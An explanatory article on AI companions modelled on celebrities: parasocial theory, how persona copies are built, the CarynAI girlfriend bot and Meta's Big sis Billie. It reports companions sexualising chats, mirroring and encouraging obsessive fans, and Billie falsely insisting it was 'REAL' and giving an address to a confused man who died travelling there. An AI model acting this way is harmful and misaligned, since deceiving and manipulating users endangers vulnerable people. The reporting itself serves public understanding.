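# AI Companions Modelled on Celebrities: Trust, Attachment and Responsibility

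## Parasocial relationships and AI companions modelled on real people

An AI companion is a chatbot designed for a continuing personal relationship with its user, whereas an ordinary assistant only helps with tasks. Some companions imitate famous people, so a fan can talk at any hour to software with a singer's face, an actor's voice or an influencer's turns of phrase, and can treat it as a friend, adviser or lover. Some companies pay the celebrity for permission, while others copy the likeness without asking.

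Whether a celebrity agreed to an AI companion and whether anyone looked after the person who talks to it are separate questions that are easy to confuse. A celebrity can sign a careful contract for a bot that then gives a lonely user terrible advice, and a fan can spend a harmless evening with a bot the celebrity has never heard of. Both questions arise because people form real feelings for famous strangers, as they did long before those strangers could seem to reply.

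### Intimacy with strangers

In 1956, the social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl published an essay on the hosts of American radio and television shows. Audiences felt they knew these announcers, quizmasters and interviewers in something like the way they knew their friends. Horton and Wohl coined the term "para-social" for this seeming face-to-face relationship.

They explained it by what the performer does. The host looks into the camera and speaks to "you". The show airs at the same time every week, so viewers can plan around it and build up shared memories. Between the formal items, the performer makes small talk, as if at an informal gathering, and leaves gaps where a viewer might answer. The performer tries "to eradicate, or at least to blur, the line" between show and audience (quoted by the communication scholar Tilo Hartmann in his chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial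 Experiences*, edited by Forster, 2023).

Viewers can warm to the performer or switch off, but they cannot change the subject. Horton and Wohl described the interaction as "controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development", a passage that Seymour and Van Kleek (2021) cite in *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants*. In *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships*, the media psychologist Holger Schramm writes that the figure's actions reach the viewer, but the viewer's reactions do not reach the figure.

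Parasocial relationships can also form outside television. Podcast hosts speak directly to listeners on a regular schedule, often during private moments such as the commute or the last half hour before sleep, and *A content analysis of the characteristics of the popular mental health podcasts* links these habits to listeners' trust in them. Hartmann describes an experiment on Twitch, a live-streaming site, in which the streamer thanked viewers by username, thanked everyone at once, or thanked nobody. Even viewers who got only the collective thank-you felt more involved in an exchange than those who got none.

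Researchers at first used "parasocial interaction" and "parasocial relationship" interchangeably, as *Construct validation and measurement invariance of the Parasocial Relationships in Social Media* notes, and now mostly distinguish them. A parasocial interaction is the feeling, during one encounter, of being in a two-way exchange with a media figure. A parasocial relationship is a lasting one-sided bond that continues between encounters. For example, a viewer who feels greeted by a newsreader is having a parasocial interaction, while one who worries about the newsreader's health during the summer break has a parasocial relationship. The relationship can form without the interaction, since people grow fond of characters who never look into the camera.

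Hartmann and a colleague wrote a six-item questionnaire to measure parasocial interaction. It asks whether the figure on screen seemed aware of the viewer, attentive and responsive. Respondents usually agree least with the last item, that the figure reacted to what they said or did. That answer makes sense for television viewers but would be strange from chatbot users, because a chatbot replies to what they say.

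### When the figure answers

AI companions react to what their users write, so researchers disagree about how far Horton and Wohl's account applies to them. Hartmann argues that talking to a chatbot is not parasocial at all, because parasocial interaction is by definition not reciprocal. Hartmann also notes that other fields already study why people treat machines as social beings. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* goes further. It defines a relationship by mutual influence and argues that a user and a chatbot have one, because each side's messages change what the other does next.

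The Cambridge Dictionary widened its definition of "parasocial" in September 2025 to include feelings for artificial intelligence, according to *From virtual attachments to real-world fertility desires*. *Emotional AI and the rise of pseudo-intimacy* uses the term "interactive parasociality" because users perceive a reciprocity that does not exist.

A fan who chats with a bot of a singer has a real exchange with a program and a one-sided bond with a singer who does not know the fan exists. Sydney Lopez and Laramie Taylor, communication researchers at the University of California, Davis, draw this distinction in *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* (2026), a study of people who talk to bots of their favourite characters and stars. The exchange is real because the software's replies depend on what the user writes, but the person portrayed takes no part in it: "it is the AI that is engaging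 in the quasi-social interaction". Even so, each apt reply makes the fan feel closer to the singer.

This also fits Hartmann's stricter scheme better than one might expect. He allows that an encounter in interactive media can still be parasocial if it feels more reciprocal, more personally directed or more mutually intimate than it is. He was thinking of YouTubers and streamers, who answer a few followers and leave thousands unanswered. A chat with a celebrity bot may have these three qualities as an exchange with the program, but as an exchange with the celebrity it only seems to have them.

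Lopez and Taylor add that many of the fans whose Reddit comments they studied liked the bot because they could rehearse, confess or misbehave without a human witness. The same conversation can therefore be social towards the program, parasocial towards the star, and asocial as a way of avoiding people. Their argument covers fictional characters as well as celebrities, but a bot of an actor, unlike a bot of a cartoon hero, imitates a real person whom the company could have asked for permission, whom the bot can misrepresent, and whom a user might try to meet.

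Parasocial and two-way relationships are even harder to tell apart with influencers, because influencers sometimes do write back. According to research that Hartmann reviews, followers often believe that an influencer would in principle answer them personally. They may therefore take a message in a favourite YouTuber's name for a real one they were lucky to get, whereas most people would find a message in a film star's name odd.

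An AI companion strengthens most of the features that made broadcasting feel intimate in the 1956 description. The bot can address the user by name, is always available instead of appearing once a week, and can continue the small talk indefinitely. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of roleplay on the chatbot platform Character.AI, suggests that this responsiveness may make the bond more potent than the older one-way kind. Some users reported skipping real engagements to stay on the site. These are self-reports from heavy users, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

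AI companions modelled on celebrities differ from television hosts in who controls what is said. A television host decides what to say, together with producers and scriptwriters. With a companion, the user picks the subject, a model generates the sentences and a company sets the limits. The celebrity chooses none of the words, even when they have signed a licence.

### What a company can borrow

A chatbot's persona is the name, appearance, voice, history and manner it presents. Lopez and Taylor explain that a Character.AI persona consists of a name, a picture, an opening greeting, a set of personality traits and some narration to start the story. In *Explaining companion chatbot* (2026), the trade journalist Luis Rijo writes that companion chatbots are usually built as a language model with three layers around it: the persona definition, a memory of earlier conversations, and human-like cues.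 Court filings about Character.AI listed cues such as typing indicators, an occasional "um", and pauses that imitate someone composing a reply. Rijo observes that these cues do not improve the answer, but they make it easier to read as coming from a person.

Legislators in California and New York have defined AI companions by what they do. California's law of October 2025 covers systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that remember past sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up conversations about personal matters. As Rijo describes them, neither definition depends on whose likeness the bot uses. California also excludes bots in video games and standalone voice assistants, though celebrity voices have appeared in both.

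Companies can use more or less of a real person to create a persona. In the fullest version, they use the person's name and face, usually with the voice and life story, and present the bot as that person or an official double. A computer-made copy of an identifiable person's face, voice or conversation is called a digital replica.

A company can also use only a person's voice. Amazon sold a Samuel L. Jackson voice for its Alexa assistant, which was otherwise mostly unchanged. A voice clone is synthetic speech from a system that has learned the voice from recordings of the person.

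Copying a person's manner of speaking takes little effort. *Social Media Clones* (2025) prints the instruction that its researchers used to make chatbots imitate particular people. They instructed the model to be the person, follow the talking style in a sample of their conversation, match the average length of their replies, and give their name only when asked. The people being imitated supplied the samples themselves, but a celebrity's published interviews would presumably work as well, without the celebrity's help.

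Some AI companions use a celebrity's face for a different character. Meta's "Big sis Billie" had the face of the model Kendall Jenner but its own name and personality. This kind of companion formally borrows the least of a celebrity's identity, because Billie was not supposed to be Jenner, but it can seem to users to borrow the most because they see the famous face. How much of an identity the contract covers therefore doesn't determine how much of it the user sees.

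### Who supplies what

A companion of this kind usually involves three parties. The licensor is the celebrity, estate or rights holder who permits the use of the likeness, normally for pay. The deployer is the company that runs the companion and offers it to the public. The model developer trains the underlying language or voice model.

```
Licensor -------- permission to use the likeness --------> Deployer
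Model developer -- language or voice model --------------> Deployer
Deployer -------- the companion -------------------------> User
```

One firm can fill two of these places, as Meta does when it runs companions on its own models. On open platforms, the deployer may not write the persona. According to Rijo, Character.AI users had created more than eighteen million characters by the spring of 2026. When a company copies a celebrity without asking, the first line of the diagram disappears, but the rest works as before and the user may notice no difference.

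Consent is a matter for that first line, and protection is mostly a matter for the last one, though the model that the developer supplies can help or hinder it. No line runs between the licensor and the user, although that is the connection the user is likely to feel most strongly.

### Trust, attachment and belief

When people are said to be "taken in" by these bots, it can mean that they trust the bot, feel attached to it, or believe it is a real person. Trust is reliance on what the bot says. Seymour and Van Kleek use a definition from research on decision software, which combines confidence in a system with willingness to act on its advice. Attachment is feeling bonded to the bot, and it shows in how much someone minds losing it. Belief in reality is thinking that a real person is writing the replies, whether the celebrity or an employee.

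Researchers do not always separate trust from attachment. *Characterising the Influence of Parasocial Experience on the Media Figures' Audiences* defines parasocial attachment partly by trust, so its definition cannot be used to study whether someone has one without the other. The two do tend to occur together. In Seymour and Van Kleek's survey of 500 voice assistant users, people who described a closer relationship with the device also trusted it more and saw it as more human, though a survey of this sort cannot show which came first. *Empathetic responses by AI legal assistants and user over-disclosure* (2026) more usefully treats trust, attachment and the sense of a social presence as separate concepts even when they rise together.

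Evidence suggests that people can become attached to an AI without believing it is a person, though many assume this belief is necessary. In experiments in the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people applied social rules to computers while fully aware that they were machines. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025) reports interviews with fans of Neuro-sama, an animated streamer run by a language model. The fans accept that it is software but still call it a friend or a daughter.

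A famous identity is not necessary for attachment either. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 people who already used AI companions talk once a week to a plain chatbot with no special design. By the third week, their views of it were growing closer to their views of their own companions. Some of this was probably habit carried over from those companions. Even so, conversation alone seems to produce much of the attachment, and any effect of a celebrity's likeness is added to that.

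Trust, attachment and the belief that the real person is replying can each occur without the other two. In an invented example, a company licenses the likeness of Nora Vale, a television gardener, and sells a companion in her name. Ruth asks it one question about blight, sprays her tomatoes as it recommends and closes the app. She trusts it, though she knows it is a program and feels nothing for it. Daniel talks to it every night and is wretched when the servers go down for a weekend. He is attached to it, but he knows it is a program and has looked up everything it tells him since it gave him bad advice about garlic. Ines gets a single message and believes that Vale is typing, but she neither trusts her nor feels attached to her, and she blocks the account because she finds her pushy.

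A notice reading "this is an AI" would correct Ines's mistake. Ruth and Daniel already know they are using an AI, though Ruth may have just ruined her tomatoes and Daniel is not sleeping.

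## CarynAI: an influencer's licensed copy sold as a girlfriend

In May 2023 a start-up called Forever Voices began selling conversations with CarynAI, a voice chatbot that imitated the American influencer Caryn Marjorie and presented itself as a girlfriend. Marjorie, then 23, had agreed to the copy and promoted it herself. She said in the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands chatted with this AI ‘virtual girlfriend.’ Then things got even weirder* (2023) that her fans felt "like they're finally getting to know me" while remaining "fully aware that it's an AI". If she was right, they were attached to the bot without believing it was her.

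### Eight months

Marjorie had 1.8 million Snapchat followers, almost all of them men, and posted more than 250 items a day. Fans sent her between 100,000 and 500,000 messages daily. She told *Fortune* that she wanted a copy that could talk to all of them (Sternlicht, 2023, *A 23-year-old Snapchat influencer used OpenAI’s technology*).

John Meyer, the founder of Forever Voices, had built a bot to imitate his dead father, and then sold pay-per-minute chats with imitations of Steve Jobs, Taylor Swift and Donald Trump on the messaging app Telegram. CarynAI was the company's first romantic companion. Its developers analysed 2,000 hours of Marjorie's YouTube recordings to model her speech and personality, and connected the result to GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. After about a week of invitation-only testing on Telegram, the bot opened to the public on 9 May at a dollar a minute.

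CarynAI earned $71,610 in its test week from about 1,000 users, 99% of them men. This is the best-documented figure, because Marjorie's business manager showed Sternlicht the income statement. Sternlicht reported in *The $1-a-minute ‘virtual girlfriend’ bot has seen a surge in users* (2023) that, three days after the public launch, the manager said 8,000 people had paid for ten minutes or more within 48 hours and described a six-figure payout, but would no longer share financial statements. The claim is plausible, since 8,000 people paying $1 a minute for ten minutes each would have spent $80,000. Some coverage cited earnings of $5 million a month, but that was only Marjorie's hope, and it assumed 20,000 regular subscribers.

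Marjorie had told Sternlicht that the bot did not respond to sexual advances. Sternlicht tested it and found that it did, in detail, although it did not raise the subject first. Within days Marjorie and Forever Voices said the bot's sexual language had surprised them. Sternlicht was unconvinced, reasoning that a team selling a virtual girlfriend should have expected it. Academics who tested the bot for The Conversation found that it steered the talk towards sex itself. The bot may have changed between the two tests, as Sternlicht's took place in its first days.

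Marjorie also received death threats from people who called her evil on religious grounds, and she reported the threats to the FBI. CarynAI stopped taking new customers, then reopened to 500 a day. Sternlicht linked the halt to the threats and the surge in attention. A month later, Marjorie gave the *Los Angeles Times* a different reason for the limit. She said she had seen fans spend thousands of dollars in a few days, and that one had built a shrine-like wall of her photographs with the bot's encouragement.

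The first version of CarynAI went down on 23 October 2023, shortly after Meyer was arrested for trying to set fire to his own apartment, as 404 Media reported in *Users Can't Speak to Viral AI Girlfriend CarynAI*. Paying customers could no longer reach the bot. Marjorie ended the partnership, wished Meyer a recovery from what she called a mental health crisis, and promised to keep CarynAI going.

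She then sold the rights to her digital version to BanterAI, a start-up offering "AI phone calls" with influencers. BanterAI made the bot funnier and less romantic, but users became sexually aggressive with this version too. According to The Conversation, Forever Voices kept its CarynAI running for some time after Marjorie left. She closed the BanterAI version in early 2024, saying she no longer felt in control of it.

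In 2025 she gave a fuller account of her reasons in ABC News' *AI influencers compete for followers and brand deals on social media*. She said that while testing the bot she had received a reply that could have led a severely depressed user to do "something very dangerous". She also played the reporters two recordings. In one, the bot said she had needed to enter a mental health facility, and in the other it said her parents were drug addicts. She said both claims were false. The recordings are better evidence than the dangerous reply, for which there is only her word.

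### How a company builds the copy

The first step is to collect material. Forever Voices had 2,000 hours of it, or about 18 million words at an ordinary speaking pace. Later firms ask for far less. CNN reported that OhChat, a London company that sells companions modelled on performers, asks each one for thirty images and half an hour of conversation with a bot, and can then produce a copy "within hours" using a language model from Meta. Half an hour can be enough because the language model can already flirt, console and make small talk, so the sample only has to show how one person does it.

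Next, someone writes a persona prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before each conversation, much like the one in *Social Media Clones*. The prompt can also list what the bot should refuse. CarynAI seems to have had such a rule about private life. When Sternlicht asked about its family and birthday, it replied that it was a "digital girlfriend" without a "factual biography".

A prompt cannot hold 18 million words, so a system meant to draw on the person's real statements has to look up the relevant ones when it replies. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a current method in *From Memory to Behavior*. Working with CMoney, the company behind Taiwan's largest online forum for investors, they copied six of the forum's influencers, all of whom had given explicit consent. The influencers had on average 1,811 posts and 5,554 exchanges in which they replied to a follower's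 comment.

Their system uses a language model to read this archive and sort what it finds into three files, which hold facts about the influencer, habits of expression, and reactions. Each reaction is recorded as a situation, a feeling and a response, such as a hostile comment, anger and a defensive rebuff. When a new comment arrives, the system picks the three entries closest to it in meaning from each file. The model then writes a reply using these nine entries and a short profile of the influencer.

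The team tested the copies on exchanges from later months that the system had not seen. Another model compared each generated reply with what the influencer really wrote. Each reply started at 100 points. The model rated the severity of each flaw from one to five, and the reply lost five times that rating. The averages below are for five of the influencers, with replies written by the model DeepSeek-V3.2.

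| What the model received | Facts | Speaking style | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 92.1 | 42.0 | 68.5 |
| Profile and nine similar past exchanges | 91.4 | 57.1 | 72.4 |
| Profile and nine entries from the three files | 92.1 | 61.1 | 75.8 |

Scores for facts were high throughout, mainly because a short reply under a post seldom needs any. Style was much harder, and a score of 61 means that a typical reply still lost almost forty points, equivalent to two fairly serious flaws. Human raters, who were CMoney employees, scored the second and third methods almost equally, at 3.67 and 3.68 out of five. Both clearly beat an older method built around remembered facts, which scored 2.67. The three-file design may therefore add little that people notice, but examples of how someone has answered before seem to help more than facts about them.

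The test covers single public replies, mostly about investing. A girlfriend bot talks for hours about private life, where a wrong fact matters more and is easier to produce. Peng and colleagues' system misread sarcasm and made up answers when followers asked for current information. CarynAI's stories about Marjorie's parents look like the same kind of failure, in which the model lacked a fact and made up a plausible one.

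Some companies also fine-tune the model, which means changing its internal settings by training it further on the person's own words. Peng and colleagues chose not to, because persona material in a prompt is easier to read and correct. In a separate test on fictional characters, their method, running on a small open model, scored 2.69 for staying in character, against 2.68 for a model fine-tuned for role-play. If the licensor changes her mind, a company can delete a file of her statements, but it cannot easily remove them from a model that has trained on them.

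A voice clone then reads out whatever the language model writes. CarynAI's customers could send text or audio and hear answers in Marjorie's voice, including ones she would never have given.

The last part is a memory of each user. The deployer stores past conversations and feeds relevant pieces back to the model, so the bot can ask how a job interview went. This memory doesn't come from the celebrity, but it probably helps a good deal to make the copy feel like someone who knows the fan. It also means that very private conversations are kept on record. Sternlicht wrote that CarynAI's messages were end-to-end encrypted, which sounds as though nobody else could read them, but the company was one of the two ends. Marjorie later read users' chat logs and found their "deepest, darkest thoughts".

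Marjorie supplied the voice and mannerisms, and GPT-4 generated most of the conversation. In under ten minutes with Sternlicht, the bot gave facts about the war in Ukraine, suggested vegan desserts for a milk allergy and declared its love.

### Charging by the minute

CarynAI charged a dollar a minute, so its first-week revenue corresponds to almost 1,200 hours of conversation, or about ten minutes a day for each user. Marjorie told ABC News that some users spent ten hours a day with the bot, which would cost $600 a day, about sixty times what the average user spent.

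Under this pricing, anything that lengthens a conversation brings in more money, including a question at the end of each reply, a reluctance to say goodbye or a willingness to go along with whatever the user wants. Amy Webb, who runs a consulting firm called the Future Today Institute, told the *Los Angeles Times* in 2023 that she expected this incentive to reward behaviour that people would not want in real life, such as a bot listening passively while a user describes disturbing fantasies.

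Marjorie's later description comes close to that. She said the bot became "a mirror reflection" of the user, repeating what he had said and validating his feelings. Per-minute pricing may not have caused this, since chatbots tend to agree with people even without it, and the Forever Voices bot may have got this tendency from GPT-4. But a company that earns more from long conversations has less reason to correct it.

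The licensed likeness matters because it brings in people who are already attached. A fan who has watched Marjorie every day for two years has far more reason than a stranger to pay a dollar a minute when cheaper chatbots exist. Experiments would have to establish how much a familiar voice or face adds to attachment, but the business model depends only on devoted fans paying more, and here they did, including the fan with the photo wall.

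The safeguards against heavy spending were weak. Marjorie said customers' spending had prompted the limit of 500 new customers a day, but the limit could not have stopped that spending because it did not restrict how long existing customers talked. Meyer told Sternlicht that when someone reached two hours a day, the company "might" begin, "in very subtle ways", to train the bot to slow down. By then the user would be paying $120 a day. A fixed spending limit would have been simpler, but the company would have lost its best customers.

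Within weeks of the launch, Marjorie also joined Fanfix, a platform where followers paid at least $5 to send her a message that she would answer herself. Fanfix claimed she was making $10,000 a day there. Selling a cheaper bot alongside personal replies gives a celebrity a reason to keep fans attached to the bot, since some of them will want to pay more to reach the real person. It also keeps the difference between the two plain, because customers can see that they are paying extra for a person.

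Under a flat subscription, extra minutes use computing power without bringing in money, so the company has no reason to want anyone talking through the night. It still wants users to stay subscribed, and a user who would feel bereft without the bot is unlikely to cancel. Charging separately for pictures or calls brings back part of the incentive that per-minute pricing creates, because the company earns more each time an attached user asks for something extra.

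### Twins of adult performers

The business CarynAI tried out has since proved steadier among adult performers, who usually call the product an "AI twin". OhChat launched in October 2024 and soon signed twenty people, including the actress Carmen Electra. The British model Katie Price has a twin there under her old stage name, Jordan. According to GamesBeat's *OhChat brings back 1990s Playboy Playmates, with AI bodies and real voices*, the company later passed 300,000 users and 100 twins. By March 2026 it had 400,000 users, according to LLMBase's *AI Companion Platforms OhChat and SinfulX Expand Digital Twin Technology* (2026), which summarises a report in *Wired*. Neither user count shows how many people pay.

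The Playmates, former *Playboy* models, extended the idea by lending their real voices to generated bodies. The company promoted the chance to meet celebrities "at any point in their lives", so a performer can go on licensing her younger appearance as she ages.

Several more twins arrived in the autumn of 2026. In September the reality television star Brandi Glanville appeared on an AI girlfriend site, and TMZ's *Brandi Glanville Joins A.I. Girlfriend Site* (2026) joked that the copy, unlike the original, had no health problems. In late October Lily Phillips, a British performer on the subscription site OnlyFans, launched a $9.99 twin. IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Lily Phillips Launches $9.99 AI Sex Twin* (2026) reports that it offers sexual chat, pictures, videos and live video calls, all personalised. TMZ's *Porn Star Lily Phillips Plans to 'Sleep' with 10K Men* (2026) reports that Phillips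 promoted it with a plan for the software to entertain 10,000 men in a day. In November Lana Rhoades, who had left the adult industry, announced a $13.99 twin on the companion site Candy AI.

Phillips calls the twin an extension of herself, not a replacement. Marjorie used nearly the same words in 2023, when she called CarynAI "an extension of my consciousness" that would never replace her. The performers most clearly control their own time and bodies. According to IBTimes UK's *Ex-Adult Star Lana Rhoades Launches $13.99 AI Twin To Continue Career* (2026), Rhoades can sell explicit material without physically performing it. But nobody can approve each reply or picture in advance when the twin makes it on demand for one customer.

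There is a real case for these products. The performers are adults selling something they already sold, to customers who know it is generated. A performer can earn money from her twin while she sleeps, without the messages, the filming and the physical risks of the work. CNN reported that OhChat's pitch to performers was that they need not touch the twin at all and could just "receive money into your bank account". For someone like Rhoades, who wants the income but not the scenes, that is a better offer than the industry used to make. Some lonely users may also gain a little comfort for the price of lunch, although the companies have very little evidence for their claims to cure loneliness.

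Phillips's position is also stronger than Marjorie's was. Marjorie, a lifestyle influencer, had said that her copy would not respond to sexual advances, but it did, in her voice. Phillips is deliberately selling sexual conversation, so the objection that the bot sexualises someone against her wishes does not apply to her, provided the bot stays within the limits she set.

Her consent does not resolve the objections about users. A fan can still spend more than he can afford on her AI twin, and a depressed fan can get a dangerous answer from it. Robert Brooks, an evolutionary biologist who has written a book on artificial intimacy, worried in Sternlicht's report about teenagers learning relationship skills from such bots. He allowed that people might instead become more socially adept, but doubted that many companies would want to design for that.

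CarynAI invented stories about Marjorie's parents as well as about her, and a twin that improvises a private life may do the same to a performer's former partner or children, none of whom agreed to it. The effect on the performer's own safety is harder to judge. Marjorie has bodyguards and fears for her safety, and CarynAI may have added to the danger, but stalkers had broken into her home before it existed, and she already had round-the-clock protection when it launched.

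Withdrawing consent is a more practical worry. After Marjorie ended her partnership with Forever Voices, the company kept running its copy of her. Peng and colleagues recommend that influencers be able to switch off their personas or withdraw consent, and that companies build personas only for people who have explicitly authorised them. A careful contract could secure both. They also recommend that a person review generated replies before publication, especially sensitive ones. That is feasible for a finance influencer answering comments on a forum, but a companion site would need staff to read intimate conversations as they happened, and a $9.99 twin could hardly cover the cost.

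## Big sis Billie: from Kendall Jenner's likeness to a user's death

Caryn Marjorie's chatbot copy used her own name, and when it went wrong she answered for it publicly and eventually closed it. In September 2023 Meta made a looser arrangement with a group of celebrities, who lent their faces to chatbots with different names and personalities. Meta kept one of these characters, Billie, in use after it stopped using Kendall Jenner's face for her. In March 2025 a confused 76-year-old man left home at night to meet Billie, fell on the way and died.

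### Twenty-eight characters

Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) announced 28 chatbot characters that people could message on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. It listed fourteen celebrities who would "play and embody" some of them, with others, including the adventurer Bear Grylls, to join within weeks. Some parts were close to the celebrity's real work. The chef Roy Choi became Max, a sous chef with cooking tips, and the former quarterback Tom Brady became Bru, who argued about sport. Others were far from it, with the basketball player Chris Paul as Perry, a golfer, and the tennis champion Naomi Osaka as Tamika, an anime fan. Kendall Jenner, a model and reality television star, became Billie, whom Meta described as a "No-BS, ride-or-die companion".

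Each of these characters had its own profile on Instagram and Facebook. Meta said that talking to its characters "should feel like talking to familiar people", and that it had brought in celebrities to build on this. The company therefore chose famous faces because they were familiar, whether or not they made the characters feel that way to users.

Meta compared the celebrities to actors playing roles in a film, according to Fortune (2023). Fortune noted that the bots looked exactly like the people they were modelled on, and that younger users might not grasp the difference between Jenner and Billie. Meta's comparison is reasonable in one respect, since people don't hold a film actor to her character's opinions. But a film actor can read her lines in advance and her part ends with the film, whereas software generated Billie's lines during chats and Meta kept the character going without Jenner.

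In its launch post, Meta promised that influencers who wanted AI versions of themselves would have to approve them and would control them directly. It made no such promise about characters like Billie.

Meta reportedly paid top creators as much as $5 million, according to Business Insider's *Meta scraps celebrity AI chatbots after less than a year* (2024), though Jenner may have received less. But none of the characters attracted a particularly big following, according to a report by The Information quoted in Siegler's *RIP Meta's Celebrity AI Chatbots*, and Meta removed them in the summer of 2024, less than a year after the launch. In a statement reprinted in BusinessGhana's *Meta scraps celebrity AI chatbots after less than a year*, a spokesperson said the bots had provided lessons for AI Studio, a Meta tool that lets anyone create a character.

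### Billie without Jenner

In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz (2025) found that Meta had left a variant of Billie running on Facebook Messenger under the name "Big sis Billie". It was still an older sister who offered personal advice, and it opened conversations with the same words as before, introducing itself as "your older sister and confidante" and promising to help with any problem.

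The first Billie had used an AI-generated image of Jenner, who had promoted the character in a Facebook video. For the new version, Meta in effect recast the part, replacing Jenner's likeness with a stylised picture of a different dark-haired woman.

This was possible because the likeness was only one part of the persona, so Meta could remove Jenner's face and keep the name, the role and the greeting. If Jenner's permission had run out, her side presumably wanted her image removed, but removing it did not make the bot safer to talk to. Horwitz does not report what her contract covered or whether she knew that the character was still in use.

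Meta wrote the persona for Big sis Billie itself, whereas users create most of the thousands of other chatbots on its platforms from a template. Meta, rather than an outside author, was therefore responsible for making the character flirtatious and leaving out a warning.

### A conversation of a thousand words

Thongbue Wongbandue came to the United States from Thailand speaking no English, and washed dishes to pay for a degree in electrical engineering. He kept working in kitchens after he graduated, and at one time cooked at the Four Seasons Restaurant in New York. On his 68th birthday, in 2017, he had a stroke. He recovered physically but could no longer concentrate well enough to cook, even at home.

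Apart from spending time with his wife, Linda, and their two children, he socialised mainly on Facebook, often sitting up late to write to friends in Thailand. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood in Piscataway, New Jersey. Linda had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

The user's family gave Reuters the transcript of his chats with Big sis Billie, which is about a thousand words long. It is unclear how he first came across the bot. His first message was the letter "T", apparently a typing error, and the bot replied. According to his daughter, Julie, every message it sent after that was "incredibly flirty" and ended with heart emojis.

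Wongbandue at first addressed Billie as his sister. He invited her to visit him in the United States and promised to show her a wonderful time. The bot answered that he was making it blush and asked whether he meant a "sisterly sleepover" or was hinting at something more. In often garbled messages, he explained that he had had a stroke and was confused, but that he liked her. Horwitz, who had the whole transcript, writes that Wongbandue never expressed a wish for romantic roleplay or physical intimacy.

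He then wrote that he was not going to die before he met her. The bot replied that it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love". This seems to have unsettled him, because he suggested they wait and see, and meet first. The bot asked whether it should come to New Jersey that weekend. He offered to go to her instead, and it said it was only a twenty-minute drive away, across the river, and could leave the apartment door unlocked for him.

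Wongbandue asked whether she was kidding and said he was going to have a heart attack. Then he asked, several times, whether she was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" the bot replied. When he asked where she lived, the bot gave him an apartment number at 123 Main Street in New York and a door code, BILLIE4U, and asked whether it should expect a kiss when he arrived.

Wongbandue had raised the idea of a visit himself early on. The bot made it romantic, gave him a date and an address, and assured him that someone would be there. Horwitz told Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, that the bot was "the only party that was directly pushing physical romantic contact".

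On the morning of 25 March Linda found her husband packing a suitcase to see a friend in New York, where he had not lived for decades. He would not say who the friend was, and she feared someone was luring him there to rob him. She put Julie on the phone to him, had him help with an errand, got him talking to neighbours and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police. The officers said they could not stop him from leaving, but they persuaded him to carry an Apple tracking tag in his jacket.

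At 8.45 that evening he set off for the train station at a jog, pulling a roller bag. His family watched on a map as the tag travelled about two miles, stopped beside a car park at Rutgers University, and then appeared outside a hospital emergency room. He had fallen and injured his head and neck, and he was not breathing when the ambulance arrived. He died on 28 March, after three days on life support.

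The family opened Messenger on his phone the day after the fall and found the conversation. When Julie told her mother that the woman in it was an AI, Linda answered, "It's a what?"

### What the screen showed

Wongbandue's chat contained signs that Billie was a machine and signs that she was a person.

| Sign | What it suggested | When he could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI generates the messages, some of which may be inaccurate or inappropriate | A machine | At the top of the chat, until the bot's first few messages pushed it off the screen |
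| The letters "AI" in small type under the name | A machine | Throughout |
| Blue check mark beside the profile picture | A person | Throughout |
| Place in his Messenger inbox, with friends and family | A person | Throughout |
| Assurance that she was "REAL" | A person | When he asked |
| Street address and door code | A person | When he asked where she lived |

The check mark is the oddest of these. Meta says it shows that a profile is authentic. Here it was presumably meant to confirm, accurately, that Big sis Billie was Meta's own character and not an imitation. But a man who had never heard of AI characters could easily take a check mark next to a woman's name and picture to mean that she was a real person.

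Billie's place in Wongbandue's inbox probably mattered too. Someone who wants a companion from Replika or Character.AI has to find the service and open an account, and learns what kind of thing it is by doing so. Meta's bots appear alongside messages from people, as Horwitz pointed out to Hendrix. Billie was at the top of Wongbandue's inbox, just above his friends in Thailand and his family. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Reuters that users have learned to treat these inboxes as personal, so a bot placed there seems more human.

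The address and the twenty-minute drive should have made Wongbandue doubt Billie. "123 Main Street" is a typical sample-form address, and Piscataway is about thirty miles from Manhattan, too far to drive in twenty minutes. Wongbandue had lived and worked in New York and would once have known that. His failure to notice suggests how much the stroke and the later confusion had affected him.

The two signs that Billie was a machine were small or soon out of sight, and the notice appeared before he had any doubts. When he later asked the bot whether it was real, it told him that it was. Robert Mahari of Stanford University, one of nine respondents in Hendrix's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), doubted that a one-line disclaimer is enough, partly because it is hard to ensure that the companion will not contradict it. Several US states now require such notices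 by law, but users may still believe a companion that denies an accurate notice.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta's internal document "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" set out what its chatbots could say. Horwitz saw a copy and reported on it in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, published by Global News. The document was more than 200 pages long, and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Employees and contractors who built and trained the models used it to judge which answers were acceptable. According to the standards, the examples of acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

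These rules allowed bots to engage in romantic roleplay with adults and in "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The document included sample lines for the conversations with children, but ruled out describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's AI products were open to users aged 13 and over.

Meta's policies also did not require information to be correct, so a bot was allowed to tell someone that advanced colon cancer was usually treated by poking the stomach with healing crystals. Yet the rules barred Meta's assistant from giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice with phrases such as "I recommend".

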